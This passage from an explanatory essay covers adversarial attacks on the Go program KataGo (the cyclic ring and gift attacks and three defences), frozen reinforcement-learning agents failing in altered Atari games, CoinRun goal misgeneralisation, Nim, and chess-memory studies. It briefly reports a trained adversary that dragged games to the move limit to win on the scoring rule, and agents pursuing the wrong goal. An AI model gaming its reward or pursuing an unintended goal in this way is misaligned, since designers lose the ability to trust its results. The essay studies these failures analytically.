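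Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. The page *Human games* on the project's website lists his results. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, without computer help during play. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. He also beat the program after giving it nine stones, a head start that would make a top professional practically certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

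Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt. So the adversary had found a strategy that a person could understand and adapt, not just a memorised sequence of moves that worked against one network.

The novice who beat the adversary was Tony Wang, the paper's first author. He won by 65.5 points with one colour and 36.5 with the other, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The adversaries were at a disadvantage because their searches predicted KataGo's replies rather than his. The researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the results, since the cyclic attack transfers poorly even between some versions of KataGo.

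### A loop that no single scale can represent

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and a human novice beats the adversary. Suppose that each of them had a single Elo rating: $r_A$ for the adversary, $r_K$ for KataGo and $r_N$ for the novice. Whatever the numbers are, the three differences around the loop must add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_K) + (r_K - r_N) + (r_N - r_A) = 0$$

But a player who usually wins must have the higher rating, so all three differences must be positive. Three positive numbers cannot add up to zero, so at least one prediction must be wrong, no matter how many games are collected.

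People who rate Go programs know about this problem. KataGo's training site rates each new network in games against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But the others are all KataGo networks too, and according to the site, its ratings may be slightly inflated as a result. Games within this pool can't reveal a weakness that only an outside opponent would exploit.

The size of the loop was a surprise because Czarnecki and colleagues had made a plausible argument, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), that loops should fade away at high levels of play. Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this argument. Czarnecki and colleagues compare a game to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of non-transitivity at each level. The top is wide in the middle, where many flawed styles beat one another in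 circles, and narrows to a point at perfect play. On this view, self-play might go round in circles early in training, but comparisons that involve a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive.

Some versions of the claim are consistent with the evidence. The loop includes a novice and a program that plays like a beginner, so it provides little evidence about whether loops are common among players who are good against everybody. A perfect player could not be part of such a loop, because no opponent has an advantage over perfect play. The simplest way to reconcile the claim with the loop is to conclude that KataGo, despite its lead over humans, is still far below the tip of the top. That makes the claim less reassuring, because a high rating was supposed to show that an agent had reached the narrow part.

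### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the same comments. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board, and information about a distant stone moves one step per layer. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing subtotals along its stones. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to the west.

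The method works for a chain of stones, even one with branches, because every subtotal eventually reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the subtotal can go round again and recount the same liberties, because nothing marks them as already counted. If a ring has five liberties, the subtotal would be five after one lap and ten after two, making the group look much safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to track where each subtotal came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity.

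Self-play gave KataGo little reason to learn this. Small rings around a single point are common, and a few layers are enough to take in their whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings in any danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and that a notable case turns up in professional play only every few years. At that rate, KataGo's 57 million self-play games would have included up to 57,000 such games, more than any human will ever see but too small a share of the training to make the better method worthwhile.

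There is decent evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that editing a misjudged position to break the ring usually corrects KataGo's evaluation, even if the small group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which had a closed ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These findings don't show that the network adds up liberties as Wu describes. He said he was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea.

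His account has two parts, the convolutional design and the shortage of examples. Tseng and colleagues tested the first by training a Go program from scratch by self-play using a vision transformer, a design in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's site, the program's estimated rating is 3877 with 32,768 visits, about equal to the strongest professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players.

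The transformer still lost to the cyclic attack. A version of the adversary given some extra training beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat it by playing the attack himself. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the blind spot, though it may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since an agent that plays only itself may settle on a faulty way of judging groups that its opponent never exploits. But another experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The networks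 then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of 720 games, and a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers lost 24 per cent.

A shortage of large rings in the training games would explain all three failures, since human players rarely produce them either. The hybrid's better result suggests that network design matters too, but it is not evidence of a lasting defence because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid.

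### Three defences and what they cost to break

How well each defence that Tseng and colleagues examined worked depended heavily on whether the adversary was old or newly trained. The table gives the main results. The adversary always used 600 visits, and its training compute includes that of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's |
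|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, positions added | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, positions added | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
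| | | 65,536 | 42% | |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Independently trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Adding positions to the training

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began the first defence by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo network with only 32 visits.

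But after Wang's team trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings but with slightly different shapes. A further round of training produced the version that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network.

Tseng and colleagues also restarted training from an early adversary that had not yet discovered rings, hoping to find something new, and found the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo offers its opponent two stones, expecting to capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary sets up the position so that the rule forbids the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves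 the rule forbids. Giving the stones away would have gained it nothing even without the rule.

The way KataGo counts liberties around rings cannot explain the gift attack, so KataGo evidently had at least one other serious blind spot. More search protected it better against the gift attack than against the ring attacks.

Training the gift adversary also showed how such a search can go wrong. After 475 GPU-days, it had learned to drag many games out to the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that the adversary was winning games it would have lost if play had continued. They began counting these games as losses, but 22 per cent of games still reached the limit. The adversary stopped dragging games out only after they made the penalty for reaching the limit larger than the penalty for any normal defeat.

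In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75 per cent. It started from the one that Wang's team had retrained in 2023 and needed only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of what the victim's training had used. The attack on the previous network had taken 1,098, so another five months of defence had not visibly raised the price. (The researchers put the difference down to an inefficient earlier attack, rather than to the newer network being weaker.)

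#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was meant to anticipate new attacks. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could win again or their computing budget ran out. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

Each defence worked against the adversary it was meant for, and after nine rounds the final victim could beat every adversary from the first eight. But one last adversary, trained against this victim, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

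The researchers also simulated an outside attacker who had seen none of the intermediate rounds, by training from an early, non-cyclic adversary directly against the final victim. This attacker did less well. It rediscovered rings and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another adversary, with a different starting point, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. This is the best evidence that the defence helped, because the original adversary had gone quite quickly from beating KataGo at low visits to beating it at high visits, while these two stopped improving.

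The defence made the network weaker in ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits each, the KataGo network from before the nine rounds beat the final victim 66 per cent of the time. This creates another loop among three players, two of them superhuman. The old network beats the final victim, which beats the original cyclic adversary, which beats the old network.

Defending also took much less compute than attacking. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This ratio helped the defender little, because it needed the attacks to train on and so had to supply the compute for both sides, and because each defence covered little beyond the attack that prompted it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a Go program might become fully robust if someone could generate a large enough variety of attacks with little compute,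 or if training on a few attacks taught the program to handle the rest.

#### A new architecture

The result for the third defence, a vision transformer, should be read differently from the other two because the adversary that beat it had used more than four times as much training as the transformer. Most of that training went into the original cyclic adversary, and the extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The result shows that changing the architecture does not remove the weakness, but a transformer with as much training as KataGo might be harder to beat.

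Other training methods may do better. Both teams mention training against a varied population of opponents and using the method behind the Stratego agent DeepNash, which aims directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Neither team tested these methods in Go.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A larger and stronger series began that month, but they kept to the older design because using the new one would have meant adapting their software. KataGo's training site lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, the second even larger. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer-based networks, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

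That claim is about ordinary games, where KataGo was already superhuman. The 2024 results give two reasons not to assume that the newer networks are safe. Further training had stopped old attacks but not new ones, and a transformer had the same weakness. But the newer networks are stronger, and the transformers among them are far more capable than the one Tseng and colleagues trained. Only a newly trained adversary can show how exploitable they are. Beating the original adversary would prove little, because every defended network has done that.

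### Is this only computer-assisted preparation?

A common objection is that the attackers had an unfair advantage. They played a frozen opponent as often as they liked, examined its reactions to any position, and kept whatever worked. A human champion who could not learn between games might well lose to the same methods.

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo, because a KataGo-like program had found the strategy using a substantial share of KataGo's own training budget. The essay's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if someone used one to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then beat him with it, nobody would say the computer had won. The commenter answered that it would be much less clear who deserved the credit if the player had been able to query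 a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

The objection is right about the win rate, because it would be unfair to compare KataGo's 97 per cent loss rate with the record of a professional whom nobody has studied in this way. Nobody has a frozen copy of a professional to experiment on, so we don't know how exploitable people would be under the same conditions. Human experts do have blind spots, including a tendency to fixate on familiar solutions.

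But the kind of weakness matters as well as the number of losses. Opening preparation usually works only in one line of play, and the player must still be good enough to win from the better position. The essay predicts that only another elite grandmaster could exploit whatever flaws Carlsen has, which is a plausible guess. The cyclic attack, by contrast, works from many different positions and against several programs, and the adversary that discovered it plays like a beginner.

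Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an all-knowing observer can pause the game and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose a few moves for the program. If the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, without hindsight, the program is not "human robust". The opponent's preparation is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. None of the defended programs met this standard. The researchers say that an amateur would find the right defence virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

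The test somewhat favors the human, because being asked to step in hints that something is wrong. But Tony Wang didn't need an observer to win his games, and neither did the members of the public who kept the adversary at a beginner's rank.

The objection also depends on KataGo having had no chance to learn between games, which is true only of each frozen copy. Its successors trained on ring positions for almost a year and a half. A novice who hears about the trick once can defend against all the variants, because they are nearly the same to a person. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on but kept losing to slightly different ones.

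## Experiments that change the game after training

The attacks on KataGo changed the opponent but not the rules of Go. Other researchers change the game itself. Most have used old video games, because a program can move or recolour an object by editing the game's memory, and the researchers can then have an agent play the altered version as often as they like.

### How the experiments work

In these experiments, researchers train an agent on the standard game and freeze it, so that it stops learning. They then change one feature of the game and record the frozen agent's score. Comparing this score with the agent's score in the standard game shows how many points it lost because of the change. Comparing it with the score of a second agent, trained from the start on the altered game, shows how much of that loss was avoidable.

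In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) made both comparisons on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores for each crossing. Their agent averaged 31.4 points in the standard game. In a version where some cars speed up and slow down, the same frozen agent averaged 15.8, while an agent trained on that version averaged 29.9. The altered game was barely harder to learn, so most of the frozen agent's loss came from what it had learned in the standard game.

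A low score means different things depending on what the researchers changed. New colours leave the game the same for anyone who understands it, so a large drop in score shows that the agent's skill was tied to how the screen looked. A new level or starting position keeps the rules and the goal but requires different moves, so a large drop suggests that the agent had learned responses to particular situations instead of a method that works throughout the game. If the rules change, even a perfect player of the old game may choose the wrong move, so failure is evidence only against the claim that the agent can adapt without more practice.

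Other experiments test an agent's goal by separating two things that always went together in training, such as a coin and the end of a level, to see which one the agent heads for. An agent can fail this kind of test without losing any of its skill.

### Early Atari studies

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on ordinary Breakout and then raised the paddle a few pixels. An agent trained with A3C, a standard learning method at the time, averaged 0.6 points in the altered game. Their own system averaged 41.4. It learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and planned its moves by working backwards from a reward.

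The result is less informative than it looks, because Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C in the standard game. Training was also short, at 200,000 frames compared with 50 million in Farebrother's study. Their own system had another advantage because it received a ready-made list of objects instead of a picture. When they added this information to A3C's images, its average score in the shifted game rose to 11.1, though scores varied widely between games. Difficulty recognising objects was therefore probably only part of A3C's problem.

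*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 points in standard Breakout but at most 3 in altered versions where objects moved as before.

Farebrother's team used game modes that Atari's designers had created decades earlier to entertain people, so the researchers could not invent changes that would make their agents perform badly. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate from the screen how many points each action will lead to. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

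| Game and change | Standard game | Frozen agent, altered game | Agent trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hero: play starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
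| Space Invaders: moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields and a wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders: hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

In Space Invaders, the frozen agent scored between a fifth and about a third as much as agents trained on the altered versions. The third Freeway row shows why the second comparison is needed. That version was too hard for DQN to learn in 50 million frames, and an agent trained on it scored nothing. The frozen agent's fall from 31.4 points to 0.1 therefore doesn't show how well it generalises.

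Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent at intervals during training. In the two versions with heavier traffic, its score first rose and then fell even as it kept improving at the standard game, which is a classic sign of overfitting.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made smaller changes in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, a game in which the player runs along the lines of a grid, scores for each new segment and avoids five enemies, and rebuilt it so that they could alter one element at a time. In one example, they filled in a single segment before play began, which left the agent less to do, and its score fell to about a tenth of what it had been. When they filled in several segments or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment.

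Agents trained on these two versions reached 77 and 90 per cent of the standard score, so both versions were playable. But when the researchers removed some of the enemies, even an agent trained on that version reached only 14 per cent, so a low score for the frozen agent there is hard to interpret.

Witty and colleagues found that the agent always overestimated its prospects in unfamiliar positions, much as KataGo does when its ring of stones is about to be captured. Starting every training game with 50 random actions added a little variety, and an agent trained this way scored almost twice as much as the standard one across the altered versions.

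### Making the games easier

Many of these changes made the games harder, so people might have done worse too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The paper's collection, HackAtari, has more than 220 variations on 33 games. The table gives some results for three training methods: DQN, PPO (which changes an agent's behaviour in small steps) and IMPALA (which uses a more complex network).

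| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing | The agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
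| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts to avoid | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Changing a game after training often hurts performance enormously, but not always. Two of the three agents did much better in Star Gunner when the enemies were stationary, as a person presumably would. In Breakout, recolouring the bricks hardly affected performance, but recolouring the paddle and ball severely damaged it.

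To check that the changes were easy, the researchers recruited about 130 people without selecting for gaming skill and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practised the standard game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, but less than any agent's score did. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

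The comparison favours the humans in two ways. They were beginners who always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement probably came from practice, though tiredness may have worked against it. They also had more room to improve. Blüml and colleagues measured each change as a share of the player's original score, after subtracting what random play would earn. A beginner can easily double a low score, but an agent that scores 99 in Boxing, where 100 is a knockout, can gain only one more point. The size of the humans' gains therefore shouldn't be compared with the size of the agents' losses. Neither advantage explains how an agent's score can fall from 13,525 to zero when the dangers disappear.

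The researchers attribute this to shortcuts the agents had learned, meaning cues that predict the right action in training without being the reason it is right. In a well-studied example from Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use this cue and play worse when researchers hide the opponent's paddle. This shortcut had been easy to miss because maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would if the agent were playing sensibly.

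The shortcut explanation is convincing for Pong, but a drop in score does not by itself show that an agent relied on a shortcut. In Breakout, a good player should watch the ball and paddle, so an agent that fails when they turn red may have failed to recognise them rather than relied on a shortcut. The PPO agents also saw the screen in greyscale, so they saw a new colour only as a change in brightness, which may hide an object that stays obvious to a person.

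Tests on agents that receive a list of objects instead of a picture help separate the two problems. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most changes to gameplay still caused large losses. The best agent, which chose its actions with decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests), lost less than 30 per cent of its score in 9 of the 15 games. As with Kansky's A3C agent, better object recognition removed some failures but not others.

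IMPALA's average across the altered games also stayed above the human expert benchmark. But in Atari research, "superhuman" usually means better than professional game testers, a lower standard than beating the best players. The study did not include Agent57, a later system that had passed this benchmark in all the standard games, so the results do not show how well the strongest Atari agents would perform in altered games.

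### How many levels are enough?

Training an agent on only one version of a game does little to teach it which details matter. OpenAI researchers designed a game called CoinRun to find out how much variety an agent needs. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, with the same total amount of play for each set, and tested them on levels they had never seen.

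Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that met a new level in every game, about two million in all, did best on the test. The weakness therefore depends on training and can shrink, though these agents needed far more variety than a person would. Network design mattered too, as the IMPALA network did better on unseen levels than a simpler one for every size of training set. This fits its relatively good results in HackAtari. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than standard remedies for overfitting.

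Procgen, a later set of 16 games, applies the same idea more widely. As Luo and colleagues note, good results on its unseen levels don't show that an agent could play a different game. The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they measure how well the agent handles new levels within the range it trained on.

Training on many examples helps little with cases outside their range. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small network on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The network used the same general design as ChatGPT but learned only from a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles. It solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new puzzles, which it could not have memorised because there are over ten trillion possible arrangements.

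But the network failed on a puzzle that was one move from being solved, and even on one that was already solved, where it only had to stop. In both cases it gave its first mistake a probability of over 97 per cent. The rules, the goal and the look of the board were the same as in training, but random scrambling almost never produces an easy puzzle. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. A test on random puzzles would probably have missed the problem for the same reason, and most people would have assumed that a system able to solve the hard puzzles could solve the easy ones.

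### The right skill with the wrong goal

CoinRun rewards the agent only for collecting the coin, which is always at the far right end of the level. An agent that has learned to collect the coin and one that has learned to run to the far right therefore behave the same way and earn the same reward in every training level, and adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents with the coin in its usual place and then moving it elsewhere in the level. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue something other than what its designers intended.

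A score alone would not distinguish the CoinRun agents' failure from the Amidar agent's, since both miss out on reward. But the Amidar agent stood still, while the CoinRun agents played well towards the wrong goal. The difference hardly matters in a game, but in other uses a system that competently pursues the wrong goal could do more damage than one that stops working.

The Kangaroo result from HackAtari looks similar but has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, and she also earns points for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys gone, the agents could have walked safely to the joey, but most scored almost nothing. Fighting did earn points in training, so the agents had learned to do what the score rewarded, even if that wasn't the point of the story. In CoinRun,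 the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was exactly what the designers wanted.

### A rule that self-play does not find

The agents described so far could at least play the game they had trained on. Nim shows that the training method can also fail, even on a game with a very simple solution. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

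Suppose the heaps contain 1, 3 and 5 counters. To find the best move, write each number in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If any column has an odd number of 1s, the player to move can win by making every column even. Here, taking three counters from the heap of 5 is the only one of the nine legal moves that does this. It leaves heaps of 1, 2 and 3, with zero, two and two 1s in the columns.

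The opponent's next move must change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. For example, if the opponent removes the whole heap of 3, the first player takes one counter from the heap of 2. That leaves two heaps of 1, so the opponent takes one and the first player takes the last. The method always wins because the opponent's moves always leave an odd column and an empty board has none, so only the first player can empty the board.

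Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It learned to play well on small boards but got much worse as the boards grew. Zhou and Riis put its limit at fewer than 10 heaps, though they would have expected such a program to manage more than 50. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

Zhou and Riis's explanation is that a network can't learn parity by starting with rough patterns and refining them. That approach works in Go because seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Nim, changing a single binary digit can turn a lost position into a won one, and if one heap is hidden, the others generally give no clue to the result. Self-play makes this worse because the program learns from the results of its own games. While it plays badly, the wrong player often wins, so many of those results are misleading.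 Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a network did no better than guessing at parity when even a modest share of the answers it learned from were wrong. The network's poor estimates then misguide the search, which produces more bad games to learn from.

This result doesn't show that the program learned Nim worse from play than a person would, since most people would probably not discover the rule that way either. Mathematicians know it from a solution published in 1901. But a person can learn the rule from a short explanation and then apply it to any number of heaps, while an AlphaZero-style program has no way to take in an explanation. The result does show that a method's success at very complicated games doesn't guarantee that it will work on a simple one.

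### One method, many agents

Game-playing AI looks better when it is retrained after a rule change than when its network is frozen. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2020) explored new versions of chess, including one without castling and one where players can capture their own pieces. They trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each version, just as the original project had for chess, shogi and Go. The training method worked under rules its developers had not designed it for, which is good evidence that the method is general, at least across games like chess.

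But the study did not test whether a network trained on ordinary chess could play any of the other versions, as a general agent would have to. A game designer may need only a general method. DreamerV3, a more recent system that Luo and colleagues describe, also used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model and policy for each.

Researchers can also let a trained agent continue learning in the altered game. Farebrother's team did this with a DQN agent they had first trained on standard Freeway using regularisation, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on a few of its connections. Without further training, the agent averaged 5.8 points in the version with heavier traffic. After 50 million more frames of training there, it averaged 25.4. An agent trained on that version alone for 100 million frames, the same total, averaged 7.5.

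So the first agent had learned something useful for the new version, even though it scored low with its weights frozen. The researchers suspect that part of the benefit came from a habit of moving up the screen, which led the agent to the reward more often. But in the Breakout experiments with A3C, continued training failed to carry the agent's skill over to the altered versions, and in some cases starting from the trained network made learning worse.

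### Is an altered game simply a different game?

A natural objection to all these experiments is that changing a game's rules makes it a different game. We wouldn't call a chess player incompetent for losing at draughts, and these agents were likewise trained to score points in only the original game.

The objection is strong when the rules change and the agent gets no sign of it. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, studied an extreme case, using fixed strategies that could not respond to the changes at all. They tested 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other, under 20 changes to the payoffs. They also tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as making players swap hands before showing them.

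The performance of 28 of the 30 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies changed significantly. One of the steadiest was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It was probably steady because it answers each betrayal with one of its own, not because it coped well with the changes. The two players betray a cooperating partner almost equally often, so their scores stay close whatever the payoffs are. In poker, the strategy with the highest average score across the changes acted at random, so it had never depended on the rules.

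Kejriwal and colleagues make the problem worse by measuring success as each player's share of the winnings in a pairing. The two shares add up to one, so the average across all strategies is always one half, even if a new rule makes everyone play badly. A strategy can therefore look robust without playing the new game well.

The objection is much weaker when only colours or starting positions change. Breakout with a red ball is still Breakout, and a 15 puzzle one move from its solution is an ordinary 15 puzzle. The agent failed partly because nothing in its training taught it that colour doesn't matter, but anyone who took its high score as a sign that it understood the game would still have been wrong.

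A fair test under changed rules would state what the agent is told and how long it has to learn. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019) sets out several options for contests between programs that play many games. The organisers can use games that no entrant has seen. They can give the program a description of the rules, a simulator for trying out moves, or nothing, and can allow no learning time, a few minutes or a couple of days. An older contest, the International General Game Playing Competition, often gives programs a formal description of a new game between 30 and 120 seconds before play starts. The same choices affect what the results mean when researchers test bridge players on new rules or language models on unfamiliar games.

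The test also needs a scale. If $F$ is the frozen agent's score in the altered game, $T$ is the score of an agent trained on that game, and $N$ is the score of random play, then

$$\text{share of attainable skill retained} = \frac{F - N}{T - N}$$

Random play scores about zero in Freeway, so Farebrother's agent retained about 53 per cent of the attainable skill when the cars began to change speed (15.8 out of 29.9). Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this measure allows for versions that are harder or offer fewer points. It doesn't work when the retrained agent also fails, as in the Freeway version where it scored nothing. It also can't be applied to most of the HackAtari results, because the researchers did not train agents on the altered games and used human scores to judge their difficulty instead.

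How much learning time a test should allow depends on how people will use the system. If its developers can retrain it whenever conditions change, how much retraining it needs matters more than its score without retraining. If the system must keep working while nobody can update it, it is fair to test it without retraining.

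## Laboratory experiments on human experts in unfamiliar conditions

The people who played HackAtari's altered games were beginners, with little practised skill to lose. Experts are a better comparison for a superhuman program because they have also spent years on one task under rules that hardly change. Psychologists have often tested experts in unfamiliar conditions using chess, where ratings measure differences in skill between players.

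### How chess masters remember a board

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters do not examine noticeably more moves than weaker players, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for about five seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) investigated what masters see in that time. They tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board.

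On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory at the first attempt, the Class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares instead, all three players placed only two or three correctly, fewer than the beginner had managed on real positions. The master evidently did not have a better memory in general.

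Chase and Simon's explanation was that strong players know many chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces stored in long-term memory and recognised as a unit. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but one item can be a label for a whole chunk. A master can therefore remember a castled king behind its usual pawns as one item, while a beginner has to remember each piece.

They timed the pauses between placements as the players rebuilt each position, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand on adjacent squares, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a longer pause mostly had no more in common than expected by chance. In middle games, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 fitted three types: pawn chains, castled-king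 positions, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled nearly eight per position and the beginner about five. They suspected that the master had combined chunks into larger groups, or had filled gaps by working out where pieces should be.

Textbooks went on to teach that experts lose their entire advantage on random material, although the chess result came from one master and a handful of random boards. Simon later helped to correct this claim. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 study. The advantage is small. On average, a player rated 400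 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a game position. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect such a small difference reliably.

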